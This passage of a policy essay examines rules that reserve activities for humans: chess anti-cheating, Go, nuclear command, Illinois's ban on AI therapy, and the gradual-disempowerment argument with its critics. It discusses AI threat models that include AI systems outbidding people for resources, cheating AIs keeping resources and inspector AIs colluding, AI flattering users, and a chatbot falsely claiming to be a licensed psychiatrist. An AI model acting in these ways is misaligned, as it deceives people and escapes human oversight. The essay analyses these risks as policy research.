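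TarjeiJS reported in *100,000 Accounts Closed Per Month As Chess.com Eyes New Anti-Cheating Measures* that Chess.com was closing the accounts of only 0.3% of its users each month. That share has since risen. Better detection may explain part of the rise, since the August *Fair Play Update* (2025) attributes a small increase in closures to improvements in the system. The share excludes cheaters the company doesn't catch. Even so, if opponents were drawn at random from January's active accounts, someone who played 100 games had about a 40% chance of facing at least one account that Chess.com closed that month.

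### Where enforcement fails

Losing an account is a mild penalty for someone who can open another. According to *Breaking Down 100,000 Closures a Month*, nearly 40% of the accounts Chess.com closes are at most two weeks old. Some of them presumably belong to people the site had already caught.

Statistical tests also can't easily distinguish a cheat from an honest player having a good day. With 29 million players, a test that wrongly flagged one honest player in 10,000 would flag 2,900 people a month. The threshold therefore has to be strict, which lets careful cheats through. *Fair Play Team Estimates Cheating Rate In Titled Tuesday* describes a year of a prize tournament for players with official titles. Of the 674 players who did better than a statistical model predicted at least once, Chess.com eventually closed the accounts of 3.6%, or about 24 people, for cheating in the event. It also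 closed the accounts of 0.7% of the 3,666 who never did, or about 26 people. Players who overperformed were five times as likely to be caught, but about half of those caught had never overperformed.

A single signal that a winning move exists could decide a game for a grandmaster and would hardly affect his statistics. World Chess points out that a brilliant move looks the same whether it came from decades of study or a vibrating device in a shoe. In 2019 somebody photographed the grandmaster Igors Rausis with a phone in a tournament toilet. He admitted cheating, and FIDE banned him for six years and took away his title, according to ChessManager's *Anti-Cheating Regulations To Keep Cheating Away*.

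Suspicion of cheating also does damage. In 2022 Carlsen lost to the 19-year-old Hans Niemann and withdrew from the tournament without explanation. Chess.com then concluded that Niemann had probably cheated in more than 100 online games, according to Front Office Sports' *Report Alleges Chess Grandmaster Cheated in Over 100 Games*. Niemann admitted to some online cheating as a teenager but denied ever cheating over the board, and nobody has proved that he did. FIDE's rules also cover false accusations. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, faced charges in an ethics case before FIDE (2026) that included making reckless or unfounded claims of cheating.

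ChessBase's *Malcolm Pein on Unfair Play* complains that anti-cheating officials have gained sweeping powers although FIDE events have seen hardly any cheating. The small number of known cases fits that claim, but it would also be small if the scanners deterred cheats or missed them.

### What Go players learned from machines

Go offers evidence on what happens to human skill when people keep playing a game that machines play better. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Minkyu Shin and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, a superhuman program estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the program's own choice. If those chances were 52% and 55%, the player had given up three percentage points. A smaller gap meant a better decision.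 To make these comparisons, the program generated 58 billion alternative patterns of play.

Players' decisions improved significantly after superhuman programs arrived. Shin and colleagues counted a move as novel if it produced a sequence not found in any earlier game in their data. Novel moves became more common and became associated with better decisions. One explanation is that the programs freed players from traditional openings they had assumed were best. However, strong programs became available to all professionals within a few years, so the study has no comparison group, and other changes in training could have contributed.

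A player could also score well by memorising the program's usual moves. Henrik Karlsson reports in his essay *After AlphaGo, human Go players became more creative* that about 40% of the improvement came from moves players could have memorised, and the rest from moves that differed from the program's. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) found in *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision-making?* that the gains were largest early in the game, where memorising is easiest. But players also made fewer errors, and their worst mistakes became less serious.

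Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested learning more directly in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap*. They extracted unfamiliar chess ideas from the program AlphaZero and showed them to four grandmasters through example positions. All four then did better on new positions that used the same ideas, which they couldn't have done by memorising answers. Four players are too few to show how common such learning is, but players evidently both memorise answers and learn ideas.

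Cheating is harder to detect when honest players learn from machines, because they start to choose the machine's moves. In 2018 a European online Go league found a player guilty of cheating largely because his moves matched a program's, but an appeals panel later cleared him. Not everyone finds the game worth playing when machines are stronger. When Lee Sedol retired in 2019, he said that even if he became the best player in the world, there was an entity he could not defeat.

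### Why the rule lasts

The ban on engines has lasted mainly because people want to watch and play against other people. Championships between engines have much better chess but far smaller audiences than those between people. The international federation for correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move, allows engines, and nearly every game in recent world championship finals has been a draw.

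The rule also depends on detecting enough cheating that players believe most of their opponents are honest. Chess seems to achieve this, despite the failures.

A chess player who obeys the rule against engines is at little disadvantage. Magnus Carlsen would lose to an engine, but he never has to play one for his prize money. An accounting firm that kept its work for people, however, would have to compete with firms that used AI.

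Human players also keep some leverage because audiences want to watch them. In December 2024 Carlsen left a championship in New York after officials objected to his jeans. FIDE relaxed its dress code within days, and he returned for the next event. The drivers on self-driving buses can't expect the same treatment, because passengers mostly care about getting to work.

Two rules outside games also reserve something for people, but they meet these conditions less fully:

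| | Chess | Nuclear decisions | Therapy in Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do people want a human to do it? | Yes, for its own sake | Yes, mainly for safety | Many do, but they also want relief |
| Can others detect a breach? | Often | Hardly ever | In advertising, but seldom in private chats |
| Is it cheap to comply? | Yes | Yes, for now | Not where therapists are scarce |

### Human control of nuclear weapons

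In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said it was the first time the two countries had made such a statement (The White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). An official Chinese summary made the same point, according to Dawn.

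In Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024), Sullivan acknowledged that neither the United States nor China was about to hand its nuclear weapons to AI. They therefore gave up almost nothing by complying, and a president has his own reasons for not wanting a machine to start a war without him. A government would give up more if it feared that a first strike could kill its leaders before they could respond. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Perimeter to retaliate in that situation.

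Violations would be much harder to detect than in chess. The statement provides for no inspections, and neither government is likely to let the other examine its command software. A president could also make the final decision while relying on AI for the warning, the assessment and the list of responses. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a computer's report of incoming American missiles was false, partly because it showed so few of them. A president with a few minutes and no independent information would find it much harder to disagree with the AI.

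Biden left office two months after the meeting, and the statement has not become a treaty. No public evidence shows that either country has broken it, but outsiders would be unlikely to see such evidence.

### Illinois's limits on AI therapy

In August 2025 Illinois reserved therapy for licensed professionals. *Public Act 104-0054* bars anyone else from offering or advertising it, including through AI. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but they need the client's written consent if it records or transcribes sessions. They may not let it conduct therapeutic conversations or detect emotions, and they must approve any treatment plans it produces. The act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy.

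Illinois's law prohibiting AI therapy passed unanimously. The state's professional regulator, IDFPR, can investigate suspected violations, and each violation can lead to a fine of up to $10,000 (IDFPR, 2025). The state wanted the law to protect therapists' jobs as well as patients, according to IDFPR's *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025).

Shastri (2025), in *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda*, reports that the therapy app Ash responded to Illinois's ban on AI therapy by blocking users in the state. Another app, Earkick, stayed available but changed its description from "empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care". In the Institute of Government and Public Affairs' *Q&A with Sara Gerke*, Gerke, a law professor, points out that people can still discuss their problems with ChatGPT. AEI's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy* raises the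 question of how regulators should treat meditation apps and journals that track a user's mood.

Regulators can police false claims more easily than private conversations. In Pennsylvania, investigators opened accounts on Character.AI, a site where people talk to invented characters, and found a chatbot that claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist. The state sued in May 2026 under its ordinary medical licensing law, according to Mondaq's *Character Flaw*. An investigator can't easily discover that someone talks to a general assistant about panic attacks every night.

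Gawel (2026) reports in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have sought mental health support from it, as have almost half of users in severe distress. Yet Yam (2026) found in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* that more Americans think chatbots hurt people who use them for such support than think they help. The two findings are compatible, because someone may prefer a human therapist but be unable to afford one.

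The rule can deny that person useful help. Shastri describes a trial of the chatbot Therabot, whose users had meaningfully milder symptoms after eight weeks than people who didn't use it. The trial didn't compare Therabot with a therapist, and a human monitored every conversation. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which draws on 352,649 conversations with a therapy company's coaching tool, argues that clinicians can't review every answer at that scale. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though the number of conversations supports it. Kyle Hillman, who lobbied for the Illinois law, objects to using the shortage of therapists as a reason to offer a bot to people in serious trouble.

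Other states have followed Illinois, even though President Trump had warned states against regulating AI (Levy, 2026, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*). *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists seven states with bans by November 2026, but the bans vary in strictness. A Tennessee law stops chatbots from posing as licensed professionals (Lopopolo, 2026, *U.S. states are all over the map on how to regulate AI*). Colorado lets AI take part in therapeutic communication if the therapist and client are both present in real time (National Law Review, *Colorado Joins Other State AI Leaders in Regulating the Use of AI*).

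Illinois has so far protected the name "therapy" better than the activity. Protecting the name would be enough in chess, where the rule protects only the competition and anyone may play with an engine at home. But a person with panic attacks wants them to stop, and she may not care whether the law calls what helps her "therapy". Paying for more therapists would give her less reason to turn to a chatbot, but the Illinois act provides no money for that.

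## A society in which every AI obeys: the gradual disempowerment argument

People usually care more about the result of work than about who does it, though audiences want to watch people play chess. A tenant with a leaking pipe hardly cares who mends it. Once AI can do such work better and more cheaply, employers and governments no longer depend on people for it. This could gradually disempower people in the economy, culture and the state, without any revolt by AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it could happen even if every AI system followed its instructions exactly, so making AI more obedient would not prevent it.

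### Why institutions serve people

Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states currently serve people's interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these institutions in line partly by deliberate acts, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also do so without trying, because the institutions need workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
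3. AI that replaces human labour and thought removes this need and weakens the deliberate acts too.
4. Where institutions already reward something harmful, such as addictive entertainment, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people do.
5. Losses in one institution make losses in the others more likely.
6. If the losses add up, people can no longer command resources or influence what happens, and they may eventually struggle to feed themselves.

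The third step is easiest to see in the economy. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and for over a century about 60% of output has gone to workers. A woman can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want her money, and she has money because an employer pays for her work. If AI does her job, she loses her wage and with it her small influence on what the economy produces. Protest also becomes less effective, since a boycott by people with little to spend hardly hurts a company and a strike fails if the machines keep working.

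Citizens who lose their jobs keep the legal right to vote, but the worry is that governments respect votes partly because they need the voters. A government funded by its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them and keep them productive, and it relies on most of them to pay without being forced. It also needs soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues point to *rentier states*, which are funded by income such as oil revenue. These states depend less on their citizens and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. If taxes on AI profits funded the government and machines did the policing, rulers could ignore an election with much less risk.

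Governments also listen to people for reasons other than need. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in many rich countries court them because they vote in large numbers. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is one. But Norway still needs its citizens to run the country, and the officials and taxpayers who uphold pensioners' rights expect to grow old themselves. No country has shown whether voting rights would survive if the state could do without nearly all its citizens.

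People have had some protection from harmful culture because ideas needed people to spread them, so a creed that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems write, recommend and even consume much of what circulates, a harmful creed could spread without healthy human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of "Sydney", a volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and a few lines of instructions could later bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. Behaviour can therefore pass between machines through human culture, though in this case it spread because people found it entertaining.

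In the milder version of the scenario, people grow richer while their share of the economy, and of the decisions that shape it, shrinks towards zero. Whole nations would then be in the position of the bus drivers with the generous pension. In the harsher version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and some people can't afford necessities even though the economy produces more than ever.

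### How losses spread and corrections backfire

Democracies rely on one institution to correct another, as when voters make a government restrain an industry, but influence between institutions can also harm people. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to shape legislation and attitudes to smoking. A company that profits from replacing its staff with AI can likewise spend some of the gain on lobbying for looser rules, and then replace more staff.

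Corrections can also move the problem elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen a monthly income. This could end poverty, but citizens who used to fund the state would now depend on it, and officials could threaten to cut them off. People would benefit from the economy only as long as the state acted in their interests. Similarly, a law against manipulative AI content protects culture by giving officials more power over what people see and hear.

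Kulveit and colleagues still recommend limiting AI's influence through human oversight of critical decisions, restrictions on AI's autonomy and ownership of assets, and progressive taxes on AI revenue, partly to pay for keeping people in key sectors. But they expect these measures to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the more a firm gains by evading it. For example, a bank that must have a person approve every loan will be tempted to have one employee approve thousands a day. The limits are also much less effective if only some countries adopt them. A country that keeps people in its offices and factories may fall behind one that doesn't, and the most powerful economies could become those where people have the least say.

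The first reason applies more strongly to some limits than to others. Reserving a few thousand judgeships for people costs a country little, while reserving all its accounting work would cost a great deal. Limits that cost little might therefore last a long time.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes measures that deliberately accept some inefficiency, including protected budgets for institutions that plan far ahead, a requirement that people deliberate on major decisions themselves, and restrictions on corporate money in politics. Sahoo argues for required deliberation because governments lose the ability to deliberate if they don't practise it. In a simulation, milder measures delay an irreversible loss of human capacity from 15–20 years to 25–35. These numbers are weak evidence because they come from equations that describe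 the supposed mechanisms, not from data on any government.

### A model of the bargain

How much do institutions have to need people before people are safe? Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, treats the question as a bargain between people and AI over a fixed stock of resources. People get a share *x* and the AI gets the rest. The model uses two more quantities:

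- *s* is the productivity of resources in human hands, where 1 is the level before AI;
- *θ* is the AI's independence, the fraction of its full output that it could produce if people contributed nothing.

The human payoff is 1 − *e*^(−*sx*), where *x* is the share of resources people hold and *s* is how productive those resources are in human hands. The payoff rises with *x*, but by less and less. Before AI, people had all the resources at a productivity of 1, so they are equally well off with AI when *sx* = 1, or *x* = 1/*s*. If AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, people need 25% of them to be as well off as before.

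Suppose also that sustaining human labour and institutions takes 10% of the resources. If people get at least that much, the AI can produce at its full rate with the rest. If it leaves people a share *x* of the resources, it produces 1 − *x* of its potential output. Alone, it would produce a fraction *θ*. An AI that doesn't care about people therefore gains from a deal only if *x* is less than 1 − *θ*. People gain only if *x* is more than 25%, which already covers the 10%, so both sides can gain only while *θ* is below 0.75.

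| AI's independence (*θ*) | Largest share it could leave people without losing by the deal | Can people get more than 25%? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | Yes |
| 0.7 | 30% | Yes |
| 0.8 | 20% | No |
| 1 | 0% | No |

The AI's raw capability doesn't affect the threshold, because a more capable AI produces more both alone and with people. However capable it is, an AI has a reason to treat people well while it relies on human-run power stations and chip factories, and loses that reason once it runs its own.

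Even if a deal could benefit both sides, they may not reach it. The outcome also depends on bargaining power and on what each side would have if talks failed. Suppose people would lose a fifth of what they had before AI if talks failed. A very strong bargainer could then push people's share down to about 18%, leaving them no better off than if talks had failed. They would accept, although they would be worse off than if AI had never existed.

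At *θ* = 1, the AI gains nothing from human cooperation, so people's only leverage is the damage they can do. To stay above their old position, they must be able to destroy more than 25% of the AI's potential output if talks fail. Mohseni doesn't count this as a mutually beneficial relationship, because the AI would do better if people weren't there. The threat weakens over time unless people's ability to do damage grows with the AI's output. For example, people who can destroy 30 units of output have enough leverage over an AI that can produce 100 units, but not over one that can produce 1,000.

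People who have no leverage depend on the AI's goodwill. In the model, human welfare has a weight between 0 and 1 in the AI's goals. With a 25% share and a fully independent AI, the weight has to be at least 0.80 if the AI can produce 10 units per unit of resources, and 0.98 if it can produce 100. These figures depend on how one measures the two payoffs. The upward trend also assumes that the AI's appetite for resources grows faster than people's ability to use them. If human productivity rose just as fast as the AI's, the required weight would stop rising.

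Mohseni assumes, without showing, that as AI grows more capable, it becomes more independent and gains bargaining power, and that a breakdown becomes worse for people and less bad for the AI. Any of these assumptions could be wrong. If new tasks for people keep appearing, *θ* might never reach 1. If an AI could get all it wanted without taking anything from people, they would lose nothing in a breakdown. Nobody has measured *s* or *θ* for a real economy, so we can use the model to decide what to watch, but not to predict when people would lose their leverage.

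### If AI is only a tool

An AI that only obeys has no goals of its own to bargain for, so the other party in the model is the people who control the AI. The weight on human welfare then measures how much those people care about everyone else, and independence means how well they could live without everyone else's work. If every AI obeys, the same thresholds would apply between the people who control the AIs and the rest of the population.

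Even when the owners need human work, the workers may have no leverage. Suppose a company can't run its data centres without electricians but can hire them from any of five towns. The towns undercut one another until each gets only what it would have without the contract. A union covering all five could hold out for more, and so could a small group that controls the only factory making an essential chip. That group might prosper until AI is almost fully independent of human work, while everybody else would depend on the group's goodwill much earlier.

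AI systems also have to stay obedient and well-meaning under competition. Suppose well-behaved systems leave 25% of their resources to people, while cheating systems keep everything and use it to copy themselves. If inspectors catch half of the cheats and confiscate 40% of what they have, a cheat loses 20% on average, less than the 25% it gains, so cheating spreads. If they catch 80%, the average loss is 32% and the cheats die out. But if the inspectors are AI systems from the same population, some of them will cheat too. In this example, cheating would take over once more than about 22% of the systems cheated.

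### The economists' reply

Several economists and AI executives expect people will still be needed. Mohseni discusses the argument from comparative advantage, which the economics writer Noah Smith applies to AI. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because an hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend on legal work. Computing power is limited, like the lawyer's time, so even if AI were better at everything, it could be worth using AI for the most valuable tasks and paying people to do the rest. Smith notes an exception if energy can be turned into more computing power, because it might then be profitable to take the energy that people live on.

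Comparative advantage means people have something to contribute, so *θ* is below 1, but in the example it has to be below 0.75. Having something to contribute also doesn't guarantee a living wage. If a computer can do an hour of bookkeeping for 50 cents, an employer who cares only about the books won't pay a person more than that. In the United States, the number of horses and mules fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, although a horse could still pull a cart. Unlike horses, people can vote and own property, so their future also depends on whether those rights last.

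Sam Altman of OpenAI argues that people will keep an advantage because they care about other people. Chess is evidence for this, since people still watch human players although computers play better, and the same might hold for nursing or teaching. But someone who would rather have a human nurse still needs enough money to pay one. If most people lost their wages, such jobs would depend on the tastes of those who still had an income.

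### Young workers in exposed jobs

If AI is already making workers less necessary, the effect should show up first in jobs that AI does well. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen looked for this effect in records up to July 2025 from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in jobs where people used AI to automate tasks, and were much smaller where they used it as an aid.

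The fall may have other causes. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, and a change in American tax law made it more expensive to employ software developers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a similar pattern when they left out technology firms and computer occupations, so these causes probably don't explain all of it. But the fall began around the time ChatGPT appeared, when few companies were making serious use of such tools, which seems early for AI to be the main cause.

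Broader studies from the same year found little effect. The Budget Lab at Yale reported that the mix of occupations in the US had not changed unusually fast since ChatGPT's release. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. They found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. These results are compatible with the American finding on junior hiring, since a firm can stop hiring juniors without cutting anyone's pay.

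A shortage of junior jobs is much less severe than gradual disempowerment, which would involve labour's share of income falling across the whole economy. But it resembles one mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which firms and individuals stop investing in human skills they expect AI to replace. A company that trains no junior programmers now will have fewer experienced ones in ten years, and so more reason to rely on AI.

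### Davidson's objections

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-enabled coups*, doubts that the process would disempower everyone. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that people who lose their wages can still own capital. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners, and if they do earn, governments can tax that income at more than 50% and distribute the revenue. People would also continue to influence culture as consumers with money. He expects wealth and power to become highly concentrated but to remain with humans.

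He also does not see why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would compete until they lost power themselves. They could ask honest, superhuman advisers where the competition was heading. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. He guesses that all humans losing power even though developers have solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

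This objection weakens the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control, but most people could still lose their influence. If 10,000 owners and officials kept theirs and eight billion others did not, human agency would survive only for a tiny minority.

Davidson's case for handing decisions to aligned AI is partly that human officials might come to look like ten-year-olds making big decisions. But parents' authority over a child ends when she grows up, and a court can end it sooner if they abuse it, while a permanent handover to AI would have neither limit.

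He also argues that people can respond to problems as they emerge. A coup may succeed before anyone can resist, but a slow decline gives people time to understand it, with powerful AI to help them. This is a good reason not to adopt sweeping restrictions based on a theory. However, by the time people understand the decline, they may have lost the means to reverse it. A population that can still bargain at *θ* = 0.5 may no longer be able to if it notices the problem only at 0.9. In the milder version of the scenario, rising incomes could also make people slower to become alarmed.

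Mohseni adds that a party whose power is growing can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger. The other party may then prefer to halt the process early, even if that leaves both worse off. A binding commitment would prevent this, but people have to obtain it while they can still threaten to halt the process. To know how much time they have, governments could track some of the measures Kulveit and colleagues propose, such as AI's share of national income and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes.

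Davidson also constructs a more convincing version of the argument he criticises. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs. Customers come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down long-term dangers. Those who profit from handing over control adopt beliefs that justify it, while people who object use AI less and fall behind. In this scenario, no small group can stop the process. Davidson finds the scenario worth considering but remains unconvinced, partly because it requires AI to stay somewhat misaligned for years even though millions of AI systems are working on alignment.

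### Whether people would resist

People might also fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for a scenario in which every feedback loop makes matters worse and hardly anybody organises against it. Disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked resistance. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood's writers went on strike, partly to limit the use of AI. Skilled professionals may be better at organising than the textile workers were.

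Jedlička names further mechanisms that could change the outcome. People act on what they believe about AI, so a widely believed warning may lead them to prevent what it predicts. Early decisions can fix a technology's path for decades, as when a British law of 1846 settled which railway gauge to use. Countries also differ. The European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and China's government keeps tighter control over companies. Jedlička therefore expects different outcomes in different places, not the "global and permanent" loss that Kulveit and colleagues fear. He uses the term *social singularity* for a sudden break in society provoked by people's expectations of advanced AI, and suggests that the most serious disruptions could come from such reactions as well as from the technology.

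These are good reasons to doubt any single forecast, but the historical examples also support the argument they are meant to weaken. The British government sent troops against the machine-breakers and made machine-breaking a capital crime. Workers gained more later, through unions and the vote, in an economy that could not run without them. The Hollywood writers won limits on AI after nearly five months on strike, because the studios still needed people to write scripts. Resistance of this kind works while workers can stop production. The same workers would be much weaker against employers who don't need them and police forces made up of machines.

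Jedlička's argument about differences between countries is stronger. If even one large country kept its institutions dependent on people, the loss of human influence would not be global. But that country might not be able to keep up with its rivals, and his historical analogies can't settle whether it could. He offers them as aids to thinking and doesn't claim that AI will repeat any of them.

### What experts expect

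*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi survey of 272 experts, included "loss of human agency and autonomy" among its 24 risks. This risk was not among the five that the experts rated most severe or the five they most often named as a top concern. The experts gave each of the 24 at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies took pragmatic measures against AI risks. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to democratic norms.

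The experts were more worried about AI concentrating power and wealth. On average, they estimated an 18% chance that this would cause a catastrophe under business as usual, and an 11% chance with pragmatic measures. That fits Davidson's view that the main danger is concentration, though the two risks overlap and experts may have counted the same scenario under either one.

The survey is a weak test of the gradual disempowerment argument. It looked only five years ahead, and the decline could take much longer. Deaths and financial losses are also easier to picture for an attack than for a slow social change, as the study acknowledges. The experts specialised in AI risk, and such specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do. One of them ranked loss of agency among the top concerns because people would neglect it, and thought the best chance of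 avoiding the worst outcomes might fall within those five years.

The Pew Research Center and Elon University asked about control more directly in an older survey, *The Future of Human Agency* (2023). They asked 540 technology experts whether, by 2035, AI systems would be designed so that people could easily control most of the technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. Of the respondents, 56% said no and 44% said yes. They were not a random sample, and they answered in mid-2022, before ChatGPT, so the result is mainly of historical interest, as evidence that the worry is older than current AI systems.

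### Taxes, shares and limits on AI property

Taxing AI profits and sharing out the money is the simplest remedy. It would replace lost wages and let people continue to influence production through what they buy. But a payment that officials can change leaves people dependent on those officials. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016, facing a budget deficit, the governor cut the payment to about half of what the formula in state law provided. The state's supreme court upheld the cut the following year, because the dividend, like other spending, needed the legislature's approval. Alaskans could vote the governor out, and he left office in 2018. Recipients could not vote out the officials who cut their payments in a country where elections had become a formality.

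If every citizen held shares in the companies that own the AI, dividends would be income from property, which is a stronger claim than a state benefit. Voting shares would also give citizens some say in how the companies use AI. In the version of Mohseni's model where AI is a tool, shared ownership would put the whole population in control of it, so people would no longer depend on a few owners' goodwill.

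When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in the early 1990s, many sold them cheaply and a small group of buyers gained control. A ban on selling shares would prevent this, but people couldn't turn their shares into money when they needed it. Small shareholders also seldom influence a company, so citizens would need a body that voted on their behalf and that they could replace.

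Ownership can erode too, so owning capital protects people's income better than their influence. Suppose the economy grows by 20% a year and a family's shares earn the same return, but the family spends 5% of their value each year. After 20 years, the family is about 16 times as rich but holds only about 43% of its original share of the economy. Owners who reinvest everything gain the share that the family loses. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of England's landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

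Limits on AI property address a different danger, that AI systems could accumulate their own wealth and outbid people. Such limits may last longer than most because companies lose little by following them. A company loses money if it has to employ human accountants, but it can make full use of AI without letting the AI own anything. Davidson similarly sees no reason why competition should push people to give AI its own capital. So even by Kulveit and colleagues' reasoning, firms would have less incentive to evade a ban on AI property than a rule that reserved work for people.

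The ban would still need enforcement against people who nominally own assets that an AI controls. It also wouldn't change how wealth is distributed among people. Some legal scholars would instead give AI systems the right to own property and make contracts, so that they would have a reason to trade peacefully with people. But as Mohseni replies, that reason lasts only while an AI gains more from trading with people than from taking what they have.

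The three remedies work best together. A ban on AIs owning property would keep ownership with humans, shared ownership would spread it, and taxes could top up the holdings of those who fell behind. All three depend on the state enforcing them after it no longer needs most of its citizens. A constitution that is hard to amend would help, particularly if citizens could sue over unpaid dividends. But judges and officials would have to keep enforcing it against the richest companies in the country. People have the best chance of winning these protections while a general strike could still stop the economy.

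## Limits that competitors must share: pledges, bills and treaties

Competition from one country can still weaken protections that people win in another. If a company has to pay people to check its AI systems and a rival doesn't, the rival can charge less. A government whose officials debate every AI recommendation may react more slowly than one that lets AI decide. In 2026, AI developers, campaigners and politicians proposed limits that competitors would share. Most of these proposals bind nobody, and those with penalties are far from becoming law.

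### Why competitors drop human review

Suppose two banks employ people to review the loans their software proposes, and each makes a profit of 3. If one bank drops the reviews, it can lend faster and more cheaply, so it makes 4 and the other makes 1. If both drop them, neither takes customers from the other, and bad loans reduce each bank's profit to 2.

| A bank's profit | The other bank keeps reviews | The other bank drops reviews |
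|---|---|---|
| It keeps reviews | 3 | 1 |
| It drops reviews | 4 | 2 |

A bank gains 1 by dropping the reviews, whatever the other bank does. Both therefore drop them and end up worse off than if both had kept them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the idea to AI companies, each of which would lose ground to its competitors if it slowed down alone.

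A penalty changes the result only if its size multiplied by the chance of detection is more than 1. If inspectors detect half of all breaches, the penalty must exceed 2. If they detect one in ten, it must exceed 10, which may be more than the bank can pay. Between powerful states, there is usually nobody to impose a penalty.

Rivals who expect to keep competing can sometimes maintain restraints without a regulator. Suppose each bank keeps its reviews until it sees the other drop them, then drops its own for good. A bank that cheats gains 1 this year and loses 1 in every later year of competition, so cheating leaves it worse off on average if the chance of competition continuing each year is above 50%. If cheating goes unnoticed for two years, that chance has to be above about 71%. Quick detection therefore makes restraint easier to sustain. But a government that expects AI to give it a decisive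 lead may think its rival will never get the chance to retaliate.

The dilemma also depends on what the players believe about the risks. If dropping the reviews carried a 10% chance of an accident that cost the bank 15, the expected loss of 1.5 would outweigh the gain of 1, and each bank would keep its reviews out of self-interest. Convincing governments that uncontrolled AI endangers its owners could therefore achieve part of what a treaty would. This doesn't work if the damage falls mainly on others. If the bank bore only 5 of the 15, its expected loss would be 0.5, less than the gain of 1, and it would again be better off dropping the reviews.

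### Declarations, pledges and an accord

The proposal with the widest political support is the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which was agreed in New Orleans in January and published in March. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that its backers include the conservative Steve Bannon, progressives, labour unions and faith groups. The declaration's 34 principles cover both ways of losing agency, since they include keeping humans in charge and avoiding concentrated power. Its preamble opposes a "race to replace" people in most jobs and decisions. In a poll of 1,004 likely American voters for the Future of Life Institute, more than eight in ten supported human oversight of AI. The institute had an interest in that result, and respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements, a format in which wording can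 matter a lot. Hardly anyone opposes oversight in the abstract, so the poll would have been more informative if it had asked what people would give up for it.

In July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at first, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for preparations for a slowdown, not for a slowdown to begin.

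Washington already had some power over American developers. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities. These cases show that a government can hold back a company in its jurisdiction, but not how it could hold back a foreign rival at the same time.

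Anthropic's chief executive set out a fuller plan in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants companies to slow the rate at which their models improve so that safety work can keep up. His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress.
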